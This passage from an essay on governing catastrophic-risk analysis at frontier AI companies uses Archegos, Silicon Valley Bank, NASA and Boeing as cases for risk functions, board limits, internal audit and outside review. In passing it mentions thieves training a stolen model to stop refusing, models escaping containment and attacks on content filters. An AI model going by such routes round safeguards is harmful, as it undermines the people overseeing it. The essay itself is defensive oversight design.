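The client was Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Credit Suisse let Archegos make large bets on share prices while putting up only a small deposit, called margin, to cover losses. A risk unit inside the business dealt with Archegos day to day. A separate department, Credit Risk Management, set limits on the bank's exposure that the business had to stay within. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) explains what happened to those limits. A board committee and an outside law firm produced the report after interviews with more than 80 current and former staff.

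The bank used a stress test to estimate how much it could lose on Archegos in a severe stock market crash, and one of its limits capped that estimate at $250 million. By July 22, 2020, the estimate was $828 million. In August the business urged the risk department to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" scenario with a more forgiving one called "Bad Week", arguing that Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell and that the bank could end the contracts on any day. The risk department agreed, but the estimated loss under "Bad Week" was still nearly twice the limit.

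In early 2021 the department lowered Archegos's credit rating and, at about the same time, doubled the scenario limit to $500 million. It also raised a second limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance allowed no more than $10 million for a client with the new rating. The department was supposed to resist weaker tests, but it had accepted a milder scenario and then raised the limits. An AI company's risk function could do the same by agreeing to assume a weaker attacker in the power grid case.

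Some risk staff did object. The analyst who covered Archegos warned his supervisor that the business's own risk unit was understaffed and run by a salesperson still learning the job. More senior risk managers did not press the point. In February 2021 the risk department suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion in margin. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million. The business also knew that applying the bank's existing rules to all of Archegos's positions would require about $3 billion more, but the investigators found no evidence that it told the risk department.

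In mid-March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on its bets. Both the business's risk unit and the risk department approved the payment. The bank owed the money under its contracts, but it could have demanded more margin at three days' notice. Archegos defaulted a week after the payment.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK bank regulator, fined two of Credit Suisse's British companies £87 million. Its *Final Notice* (2023) describes how UK credit risk staff identified drawbacks in a plan to raise a limit temporarily. Senior risk managers approved the plan on the day they received it, without being told of those drawbacks.

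The board's investigators concluded that the bank had adequate controls on paper but that people failed to use them. Their findings suggest that the risk department also had structural handicaps. It could see only the total size of a client's portfolio, not the individual positions, and had to ask the business to run any unusual scenario. One person was chief risk officer for both the investment bank and the British companies that held the trades, which removed a possible second opinion. Staff also distrusted the formula behind the $20 million limit, which gave them a ready excuse for ignoring breaches. This is a single case, studied because it ended badly, so it doesn't show how often such exceptions do no harm. The investigators also declined to estimate how much money earlier action would have saved.

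### What makes a challenge effective

The Archegos analyst made accurate criticisms that changed very little. US bank regulators had already described what was missing. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" its guiding principle. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. A "model" in this guidance is a method of producing numerical estimates, such as a formula for loan losses.)

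Under the guidance, critics need incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are better when they work separately from the model's developers and their pay rewards critical review. Competence means enough technical skill to dispute the details. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and support from senior managers. The Archegos analyst seems to have mainly lacked influence.

The guidance recommends judging independence by "actions and outcomes" as well as by reporting lines. One sign of influence is a record of models the bank changed because of a review. An AI company could keep a similar list of every estimate that changed after a challenge, noting the direction of the change and whether a release was delayed. If no estimate changed all year, either the drafts were excellent or the challenge was a formality. A director with no technical training could ask for that list.

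SR 11-7 also warned, a year before JPMorgan's losses, that people rarely question a model whose results favour them. A product team's failure to object to a low risk estimate is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance is not enforceable, that banks won't be criticised simply for departing from it, and that it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The new guidance, published by the Federal Reserve as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge backed by expertise, independence and standing. It adds that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation chart, which is a reasonable conclusion to draw from Archegos.

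Neither version was written for AI developers, so a company can borrow whichever it prefers. The older one is better for scenario analysis in two respects. First, it covered estimates based entirely on expert judgment as long as the result was a number, which would include the five-step grid estimate. The new one excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, which arguably includes multiplying five guesses. Second, under the new version, "an urgent business need" may justify using a model before anyone has finished checking it, with extra controls, and an AI company could describe almost any launch date that way. The older version made a similar exception, but its example was a lack of data.

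### Independence in practice

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), applies methods from older industries to AI developers. It recommends a chief risk officer who is accountable for the process of managing risk but doesn't decide which risks to take. A central risk function would support this officer, challenge managers and prepare information for executives and directors. Campos and colleagues expect deadlines and performance targets to distort executives' decisions if a company has no such officer. They propose the framework but don't test it on any company.

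The officer's reporting line should bypass research and product. The EU Code's model arrangement implies the same, since it bars this executive from running either. As Schuett proposes, the officer should report to both the chief executive and the board risk committee. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have reasons to pass good news upward and hold back the rest. At Credit Suisse, the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos two days before it defaulted.

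The board committee should also approve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. If the chief executive alone can replace the officer, the officer risks their job with every objection. The officer shouldn't receive a bonus for releasing on time. Shares in the company create a less obvious incentive to release, because a successful release may make them more valuable. An AI company that pays everyone partly in shares probably can't remove that incentive completely, but it can reduce it by paying risk staff more in cash or making them wait several years to sell.

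A risk function also needs money for tools. Credit Suisse's business unit identified, but never funded, a software fix costing about $150,000 that would have kept margins in line with the growing value of clients' bets, if the clients agreed. At an AI company, the scarce resource is likely to be computing power. Suppose a model can break into a grid operator's network in 5 percent of attempts. If testers make 20 attempts, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that all of them fail and the model looks harmless. With 100 attempts, the chance is below 1 percent. A risk function that has to borrow computing time from the research team may never get enough to run the 80 extra attempts.

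Testers also need access to versions of the model without its usual safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product may measure its refusals rather than its abilities. The thieves in the grid scenario train the model to stop refusing, so estimating what they could do requires a model that doesn't refuse. Such a model is dangerous, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. The risk function should therefore use it inside the company's most secure systems and log each session, rather than keep its own copy.

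None of this helps if the staff can't build a test themselves. People who can only read scores will miss errors in the program that produced them, like the formula that halved JPMorgan's reported volatility. The best recruits often come from research. Moving them permanently is safer than borrowing them for six months, because a researcher on loan has a reason to please the research managers who will write their next performance review.

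The risk function also needs a right to delay a decision. For instance, its head could hold a release for ten working days by giving written reasons, and only the board risk committee could shorten that. A permanent veto would go too far, because it would make the head of the function one of the people deciding which risks to take. A delay allows time for another test and moves the dispute to more senior people. Risk officers may be too cautious, because they get blamed for disasters and seldom get credit for useful products. A fixed length and a record of each delay that all employees can see would limit that.

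The March payments needed approval from Credit Suisse's risk department, which gave it. This suggests that a risk function may not use its formal power to refuse when refusing means a confrontation. Starting scenario work earlier would make confrontations rarer. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, partly to avoid pressure from release deadlines.

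### Rank, pay and losses at US banks

Researchers can't easily test whether a strong risk function reduces losses, because companies choose how strong to make it. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US banking groups that held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each group's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009 that had data. Four of the six parts of the score measured whether the group had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five highest-paid staff, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measured whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average.

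The main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days each year, which was 4.7 percent across the sample. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical gap between banks, the average fall the next year was between 5.4 and 13.2 percent smaller, depending on the method. That is the difference between an average loss of 4.7 percent on those days and one of roughly 4.1 to 4.4 percent. Banks with higher scores before the 2007–08 crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

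A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer wouldn't be the cause of the lower risk. The larger of the two estimates comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it, though a bank becoming more cautious after a bad year could. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes don't account for the whole effect, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. In their data, banks with stronger risk functions also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this link largely disappeared when they adjusted more fully for bank size.

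The study supports giving the head of risk real standing, and suggests that the title alone does little. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, including those the crisis hit hardest, but over the whole period only about a fifth of the annual observations had one among the five best-paid staff. The score doesn't measure technical skill or record whether the officer stopped anything. It also combines the officer with the board committee, so the results can't be attributed to the second line alone. Share prices reflect harm to investors, not to the public.

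### NASA's technical authority

NASA tried a stricter separation after the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven crew members. Insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers didn't pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme's managers were responsible for schedule, cost and safety, and could also waive technical requirements. Safety staff depended on the programme for resources, and in meetings they usually faced people with more information and analysts.

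The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under a similar rule at an AI company, a head of research who wanted an exception to the security standard for model weights would have to ask someone with no stake in the model's release date.

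NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to engineers called technical warrant holders. In 2006 it began moving to a system that ran through the engineering departments of its field centres, with parallel authorities for safety and for crew health. Projects still didn't control the authority's funding. The change put the authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, but also closer to centres that wanted their projects to succeed.

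In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come loose. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't appeal. Discovery returned safely, and NASA flew the shuttle until 2011 without losing another crew.

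The technical authority made sure the person accepting the risk heard a clear "no" from two senior people and had to defend the decision in his own name, whereas the Archegos analyst's warnings never got that far. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, and we can't tell from the later record what effect the authority had, because NASA also modified the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit.

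### Objections to a second line

The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, however, which Parliament created after a scandal over rigged interest rates, argued in 2013 that the three lines model had given banks a false sense of security. In its view, banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, much of the risk, compliance and audit work had become box-ticking, and the staff doing it lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

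Schuett collects similar criticisms from other writers. The second line may work so closely with profit-seekers that it adopts their attitude to risk. It may lack the skill to challenge them, or fail to realise that it sees only what they choose to show it. Extra layers of oversight also take time and money. Schuett accepts these shortcomings but doesn't think they discredit the model as a whole, and notes that its supporters have improved it over the years. Some critics would add a fourth or fifth line, but Schuett cites the objection that this would overcomplicate the model.

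Schuett's defence is only partly convincing. If every failure is blamed on poor application of the model, no failure can count as evidence against it. He concedes that past scandals are weak evidence against the model and that its popularity is weak evidence for it. The case for a second line therefore has to rest on the specific powers that line would have, not on the number of lines.

More rank, pay and access would address the commission's complaint about status but not the one about diluted accountability, and could make that problem worse. The stronger the risk function becomes, the easier it is for a head of research to assume that it will catch any mistake. Credit Suisse's traders left credit risk entirely to the business's risk unit and skipped checks they were supposed to make before each trade. This is a good reason to keep the head of research's signature on every accepted risk,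 however capable the risk function is.

Risk staff's lack of technical skill may be harder to fix in AI than in banking, because anyone who can build a good hacking evaluation could probably get a job building models. A company can at least find out how serious the problem is. Once or twice a year, an outside engineer could plant an error, such as counting timed-out attempts as failures, in a copy of a test program and see whether the risk staff find it.

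A company can't entirely remove the risk function's dependence on the research team's evidence, but spot checks help. Suppose a research team submits 40 test results and four are misleading. If the risk function picks ten at random and reruns them, it has about a 70 percent chance of including at least one of the four. The research team doesn't know which ten will be picked, so it has a reason to be careful with all 40. Spot checks can't uncover an experiment the team left out of the file, so the company still relies on the research lead's signed statement that the file is complete.

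### Drafting scenarios or only challenging them

A company can let its risk function write the scenarios and set the estimates, with engineers contributing the steps they know best. Or it can leave the writing to research and product teams and have the risk function criticise the result.

| | Risk function drafts | Risk function only challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the draft | Stronger, since the author has no release date to meet | Weaker, since the author's own department wants to release |
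| Technical knowledge in the draft | Depends on what engineers volunteer | Usually better |
| Most likely failure | An error that engineers notice but don't correct | A scenario that nobody includes |
| Independence of the challenge | Weak, unless someone else provides it | Stronger, at least at first |
| Staff needed | Enough to write scenarios, build tests and commission expert help | Fewer, but just as skilled |

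Suppose the risk function only challenges scenarios that others draft. The research team drafts a grid scenario in which a criminal gang steals the weights from outside, with a 0.32 chance of success. The risk function persuades the team to raise the figure to 0.40. Everyone feels that the process has worked, but the draft never mentioned a dishonest employee, and arguing over the probability kept everyone's attention on the gang. Similarly, Credit Suisse's risk department was responding to the business's proposal when it accepted the Bad Week scenario.

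Now suppose the risk function drafts the analysis. It starts with its own list of attackers, which includes the employee. But it never hears about the two researchers' unrecorded experiment, so it leaves the chance that the thieves train out the model's caution at 0.30 instead of raising it to 0.60. The researchers have little reason to volunteer a correction that could delay a release.

Omissions are usually harder to spot than errors, because a reviewer can check a number on the page but has to imagine a missing scenario. This is a reason to let the risk function draft the scenarios, if the company can afford the staff. A single team, such as OpenAI's original Preparedness team, is also better placed to write scenarios that cross subjects. The research team may stay silent about errors that suit it, but its engineers would find it harder to give a false answer in writing. The drafters can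 therefore ask them directly, "Which of these steps is easier for an attacker than we have assumed?"

The strongest objection to this design is that a risk function that writes the scenario can't challenge it independently. After six weeks of negotiating the wording with engineers, its staff will defend the text as their own. SR 11-7 mainly separates the people who develop a model from the people who judge it. By that standard, neither a risk function nor a research team can validate a scenario it wrote.

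A large company can divide the risk function into two groups. One drafts each scenario and estimates the probability of each step. The other stays out of the drafting meetings, records its own estimates before seeing the first group's, and then challenges the draft. Its objections should go to the decision-makers in its own words, even if the chief risk officer disagrees. Both groups still report to the chief risk officer, who may want the function to appear united, so the company also needs someone outside the function to challenge any scenario that could stop a release.

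A company with three risk staff can't do all this. It would do better to let research and product teams write the drafts and have the risk staff challenge them. The risk staff should also be able to add any scenario to the list, including one the research team considers far-fetched. They should produce their own estimate, and executives should see both figures. If the research team estimates 0.2 percent and the risk staff estimate 0.6 percent, with a limit of 0.3 percent, executives need to know about the disagreement, which an average of 0.4 percent would hide.

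### Who can relax a scenario or accept the risk

Under either design, the risk function should write the brief that determines which outcomes and attackers to study. It should be free to make a scenario harsher at any time. But once results are in, switching to a milder scenario or raising a limit should require the board risk committee's approval. Credit Suisse's risk department could relax its own standards, and each time it did, a breach looked smaller or disappeared.

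The risk function shouldn't accept risks on the company's behalf. If its head has to agree to every release, executives will start bargaining with that person, who will then have to defend the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases, is in that position.

The chief risk officer can instead sign a narrower statement that the analysis is complete enough to support a decision, with any unresolved objections attached. Without that signature, the release waits until the work is finished or the board risk committee intervenes. The officer could sign for a grid scenario with a 0.6 percent estimate, twice the company's limit, because the analysis is sound. The company's executives and directors would then decide whether to release the model anyway.

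## Deciding what the board and internal audit should keep

Directors can choose which disasters the company has to study and how much risk it may run, and they can insist on hearing from people who disagree with the chief executive. They can't write the power grid scenario themselves. Most of them work part-time for the company and have never trained a model or run a control room, and a board that drafted a scenario would later have to judge its own work.

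### Naming the ruinous outcome

The board's best starting point is the reverse stress test, because choosing a ruinous outcome takes judgment about what matters rather than knowledge of how models work. A director can ask how the company's model could contribute to a two-week blackout without knowing how thieves would train a stolen model to comply with harmful requests.

UK banks have to run this kind of exercise. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Reverse Stress Testing* rule (2015) requires a bank to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high by the bank's own standards, the bank must act to prevent or reduce that risk. Its "senior management or governing body" must review and approve the design and results at least once a year.

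The word "or" allows a bank to settle the matter below board level. The board is still responsible for the wider exercise. Mondaq's *The UK's banking regulator sets out its supervisory expectations*, a summary of guidance that took effect in July 2026, describes a bank's assessment of its own capital needs as the responsibility of its management body. An AI company would do better to let only the board give approval, because its senior managers include the people who want the release, and they might choose an outcome that the present safeguards already prevent.

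The board also has to decide what counts as ruin. Under the PRA's guidance on the rule, *Reverse stress testing* (2015), a bank fails when the market loses confidence in it and it can no longer do business, which can happen well before it runs out of money. An AI company can look for a similar early point of no return. In the theft case, this might be the moment the weights leave the company's servers, even if the blackout comes a year later.

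But the bank's definition is about the bank's own survival. An AI company could survive a blackout that killed hundreds of people, or go bankrupt without hurting anyone. Its board should therefore define ruin by harm to the public and leave the company's finances to a separate exercise.

The board could commission the grid scenario in one page. That page might describe a region of five million people without power for two weeks, and investigators who conclude that the attackers could not have succeeded without the company's model. The board would ask for several different routes to that outcome, forbid the drafters to assume a quick rescue, and set a deadline before the final training run. The risk function would still write the detailed brief and could add its own outcomes and attackers, but it couldn't drop an outcome the board had named.

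The PRA also expects a bank that finds an unacceptable risk to consider how much time it would have to react and whether to change its business plan. An AI company might change its plan by refusing to host copies of the model in a partner's data centre. Only the board can easily impose that decision on a product team that has already found the partner.

### Setting the risk limit

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology and life science companies, failed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review blames the bank's directors and senior managers for failing to manage the risks, and also criticises the Federal Reserve's supervision.

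One of the bank's measures estimated how much a change in interest rates would reduce the long-term value of its assets minus its debts. The bank had exceeded its limit on this measure on and off since 2017. In April 2022, management responded by assuming that customers would leave their money in the bank for longer. This made the deposits look like a better match for the long-term securities and lowered the reported risk, but *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a Federal Reserve report on the bank's parent company, explains that the bank was no safer. The new assumption was based on a consultant's study and some in-house analysis, although many of the deposits were recent and the bank had little history to draw from.

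The bank did something similar with its stress test for a run on deposits. At the end of August 2022, the test showed the bank was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days. In October, management changed two sets of assumptions, which cut the requirement by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish what management intended. Some of the changes might have been defensible on their own, but management made each one while the bank was failing its own test.

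The directors had also set a poor limit. Their statement of how much risk the bank could take left out the long-term measure. For interest rates, it covered only the bank's income if rates gradually fell by one percentage point over a year, but rates rose. A board at an AI company would make a comparable mistake if it set a limit for misuse by customers and none for theft.

Archegos was already a good reason to require the board risk committee to approve any milder scenario or higher limit once results are in. Silicon Valley Bank is a reason to extend that rule to changes of method. Suppose the estimate for the grid scenario is 0.6 percent, the limit is 0.3 percent, and a new way of combining the steps brings the estimate down to 0.25 percent. The new method may well be better, but the committee should see both figures, calculated from the same evidence, with an opinion from someone who didn't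 propose the change. Until the committee approves the new method, the old figure should stand. A board can simply ask for this kind of comparison, which Niepmann and Stebunovs could make only by reconstructing banks' models.

The bank's policy also didn't specify what managers had to report if a breach lasted a long time. A board can set deadlines. For example, it could require managers to report every breach to all the directors within ten days, and require the company to withdraw or restrict the model after a month unless the directors vote otherwise. The limit should apply to the outcome as a whole, not to each scenario separately.

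Directors have to judge whether 0.3 percent is the right number, because no formula can determine it. They are deciding how much danger to impose on people who have no say, so they should record their reasons before anyone knows how the next model has performed.

### Hearing disagreement directly

Silicon Valley Bank's breaches of its long-term limit reached the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew about them. Management didn't give the bank's funding problems enough prominence in its updates to directors until November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

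A chief risk officer might have told the directors sooner. In February 2022, however, the chief executive decided to replace the bank's chief risk officer. Both the bank and its supervisors had concluded that the officer was too inexperienced for a bank of that size. The officer left in April, and the search for a successor lasted until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers ran risk management, and many of them were still learning the job.

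The vacancy may have mattered less than the board's earlier habits. In a May 2022 letter that became public after the failure, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator criticised the board's risk committee for holding no private sessions with the chief risk officer. The risk and audit committees also relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the chief risk officer's and chief auditor's performance. Anyone in those jobs would have known that criticising the chief executive could affect their assessment.

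The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review acknowledges that staff wrote the review with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve also had a stake in who was blamed, although these staff had not directly supervised the bank. The letter is stronger evidence on this point because the regulators sent it more than nine months before the bank failed.

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued, alleging that the board had no regular way of receiving safety information, that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that directors didn't routinely discuss it. In September 2021 a Delaware judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers but allowed most of the case against the directors to proceed. According to *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Potter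 Anderson, the shareholders' allegations were detailed enough to show that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one claim.

*Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) places the ruling in a series of Delaware product safety cases in which the court found that independent directors could be personally liable for failing to oversee how management handled a company's core risks. The Boeing case later settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*). The judge had to accept the allegations as true when making the ruling, and no trial ever tested them.

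Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, so their directors have reason to take the ruling seriously. But it protects the public only indirectly. The shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf, so the settlement money went to the company rather than to the families of the people who died. A board might also satisfy the law with a regular safety report written entirely by management.

In both cases, directors depended on management for what they knew. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives OpenAI's board as an example from AI. The board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett advises caution about these reports because many details aren't public.

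A board can reduce this dependence with a few standing rules. Its risk committee should see the chief risk officer alone at every meeting, even when there is nothing to report, so that a private conversation doesn't look like an accusation. The committee's chair should write the officer's performance review. When a scenario reaches the board, directors should get the same separate estimates and unedited objections that the executives get. If the chief risk officer leaves, the committee should appoint an acting one within days and give that person the same power to delay a release.

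Directors may still be unable to tell which of two experts is right about a model's hacking ability. Silicon Valley Bank's board lacked members with experience managing risk at a large bank, and many AI companies would struggle to find directors who can read a test report critically. A technical adviser who works only for the board would help. Directors can also order the test that would settle the dispute instead of judging it themselves.

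Better information also doesn't guarantee that a board will act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's directors received the regulators' criticisms in plain language. The bank hired more experienced risk officers and reviewed its shortcomings, but still failed. The Federal Reserve concluded that the board had put short-term profits ahead of managing risk, and one director told supervisors that controls always lag growth. Directors who own shares in an AI company may think similarly about a profitable release. This is a good reason to involve people without a financial stake, such as the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to have a committee like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee hold the private meetings.

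### Why auditors shouldn't write scenarios

The board also needs internal audit to tell it how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports. Schuett draws on the IIA's 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards to describe internal audit's job as evaluating the company's risk management, control and governance processes.

An auditor who wrote the grid scenario would be evaluating their own work. Choosing the attackers, setting the probabilities or suggesting wording in a drafting meeting would cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Auditors can still report that the company has no scenario about dishonest employees, since that is a finding about the process, but someone else has to write one.

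The people best able to audit scenario work may come from the company's own safety teams, so recruitment can bring the conflict back. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn that hiring them could compromise independence if they audit controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. A year seems reasonable because it would cover several releases.

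### The case for internal audit and its limits

Schuett expects internal audit to find weaknesses that others have missed or have reasons to ignore. For example, a company might never test for a certain ability, or might let the people who built a model interpret its test results. Auditors could also be a contact for employees who fear retaliation, though Schuett notes that this isn't a typical part of the job.

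Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these studies don't prove that the auditors caused these results.

Schuett acknowledges that auditors would annoy busy researchers and could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and the board might then have ordered the work redone, adding weeks or months. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He concludes that these problems don't outweigh the benefits.

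Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit department did little to help. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the department's audit plans for 2020 and 2021 did not include the independent risk function, despite signs that the function was weak. Its reports to the board's audit committee left out basic information, such as a discussion of bad audit results and what managers planned to do about them. The committee didn't effectively challenge the chief auditor on any of this. The regulators didn't determine whether the auditors were under management's influence or not very good at their jobs. Either way, a board whose company has an internal audit department should ask what the auditors examined last year and what they left out.

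### How to audit scenario work

Auditors need to find out how the company estimated the chance of a two-week blackout and who could have changed the estimate, but they don't need to know whether the true chance is 0.2 or 0.6 percent.

| Step | What the auditors do | What should worry them |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the drafts | Compare every saved version of a scenario, from the first draft to the text the executives read | Attackers get weaker or probabilities fall as the release date approaches |
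| Sample the deletions | Pick deleted passages at random and ask who removed each one and why | Nobody recorded a reason, or the request came from someone responsible for the release |
| Look for missing evidence | Compare the computer logs of test runs with the evidence file | The logs contain tests that the file doesn't mention |
| Test who could say no | List everyone with the power to stop or delay a release, and rehearse its use | The rehearsed release goes ahead |
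| Compare scenarios with incidents | Check each incident and near miss against earlier scenarios | No scenario described it, or one did and nobody acted |

Suppose the first draft of the grid scenario includes a dishonest employee and the final text doesn't. The drafters may have had a good reason for the cut, such as that the passage described a real weakness in the company's security. In that case, the passage should be kept in a restricted appendix that the decision-makers can read. If the drafters can't explain the deletion, or the challengers never saw the passage, the auditors have found that the scenario was softened, or at least that it could have been.

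Auditors can trace drafts only if the company saves them. Its lawyers may object, because an alarming early draft could come up in a lawsuit. Staff may also start arguing over the phone instead of in writing. The auditors should therefore interview each drafter privately and ask what they wanted to include but didn't.

Auditors could find unreported experiments by checking the logs. For example, the two researchers who trained out an earlier model's caution probably used the company's computers and left a record. A log may not show what a test found, or even what it was for, but the auditors can use it to identify whom to ask.

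Gomez and colleagues suggest testing who could say no by looking for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision, and by checking whether any release went ahead despite recorded safety concerns or dissent. A company with no record of a stopped or changed decision may have had nothing dangerous enough to stop. A rehearsal can help show whether anyone there has the power to stop a release. A week before a pretend launch, the auditors could give the risk function an invented test result that puts the model over the limit, and watch what happens. At Silicon Valley Bank, management's risk committees could only advise, which a rehearsal would have exposed quickly.

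Auditors can compare scenarios with incidents even though the catastrophes haven't happened, because their early steps sometimes do. Suppose last year's scenarios contained 20 such steps, including an attempt to bribe an employee and a successful attack on a content filter, and the company gave each a 10 percent chance of happening within the year. About two should have happened. If six did, the company was either unlucky or too optimistic. If the estimates were accurate and the steps were independent, six or more would happen only about 1 percent of the time. But one cause can produce several incidents, so the auditors should treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that the company was too optimistic.

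An incident can also show that a company failed to act on a good scenario. More than a year before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had described the danger of a model escaping its containment. An auditor would want to know who received that warning, what they were supposed to do about it, and whether they had the staff and authority to do it.

### Scope, access, timing and staffing

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it and of governance. Most of the steps above belong to governance, which is the cheapest to audit because auditors rely mainly on documents and interviews. The findings also stay valid for longer, since committees change more slowly than models.

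The disadvantage is that governance can look sound while the safeguards are failing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed known weaknesses in its software. An audit of the grid scenario should therefore check at least one safeguard in the real system. If the scenario relies on an alarm that goes off when someone copies the weights, the auditors should arrange a harmless test of it.

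Gomez and colleagues point out that the unrestricted access auditors normally expect could create another route for theft at an AI company, and suggest giving each auditor only the access their task requires. An auditor doesn't need the model's weights to review drafts, minutes and objections. Auditors could review sensitive test results in a secure environment that prevents copying. If the company refuses access to important evidence, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, and why.

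Annual audits are the usual standard for high-risk areas, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would cover about three releases after it was too late to change them. More frequent full audits would take a lot of time from the safety staff who must answer auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues consider alternatives, including unscheduled six-to-eight-week reviews and continuous automated checks. For scenario work, a sensible combination would be a full audit each year, a short review whenever executives override an objection, and software that alerts the auditors when someone lowers an estimate shortly before a release.

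A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors understand the systems and keep sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may not trust them. An outside firm can start sooner and may look more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to more of its sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in specialists. Companies can change the arrangement as they grow. The British bank Monzo began by outsourcing all its internal audit work, moved to a mixed arrangement, and had a largely in-house team by 2024. Gomez and colleagues reason from auditing practice elsewhere and haven't tested these designs at an AI company.

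There is little public evidence that any frontier AI company has an internal audit function for catastrophic risk. Schuett examined public information and found that none of them appeared to have internal audit at all. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence of independent checks on the companies' governance or on whether they followed their safety frameworks. The frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since then don't identify an internal audit function. Google's parent, Alphabet, presumably has internal auditors, as is standard for companies listed on a stock exchange. But if they mainly examine accounts and ordinary business controls, they may never see a catastrophic scenario.

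Anthropic has an internal team whose job is to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail, and the team has reviewed one of the company's reports on sabotage risk. That review is valuable, but an internal auditor would do something different, such as checking whether the people who approved the report read the team's criticisms and what they did about them. Companies that follow the EU Code's model arrangement need someone to give the board this kind of assurance.

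A company with no internal audit team could have its board hire a head of internal audit. The auditors could begin by tracing the scenarios for one past release, with help from outside specialists and without delaying current work. They would still find it hard to criticise the board, because it hires and fires their head. At Silicon Valley Bank, the bluntest criticism of the directors came from outside regulators.

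## Deciding what to give to outside reviewers

An external reviewer doesn't depend on the chief executive for a promotion, so they can write things a risk officer might not. But the company usually chooses the reviewer, decides what they see and has a say in what they publish. Independent reviewers can also be careless, like the adviser that signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

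### Four kinds of outside work

Outsiders can test a model, review the company's reasoning, write scenarios of their own, or choose the scenario or outcome that the company has to analyze. Each kind of work needs different access and carries different risks for the company.

| Work | Access it requires | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The unreleased model, including a version without its usual safeguards, plus computing power and enough time | Someone steals or misuses the testers' access, or results leak before the launch |
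| Reviewing the reasoning | Unredacted scenarios, the evidence file, internal objections and private interviews with staff | More people learn its trade secrets and security weaknesses, and criticism may become public |
| Writing scenarios | Release plans and an outline of the company's security, with some access to the model later | The scenario may amount to instructions for robbing the company, which can no longer claim that nobody foresaw the danger |
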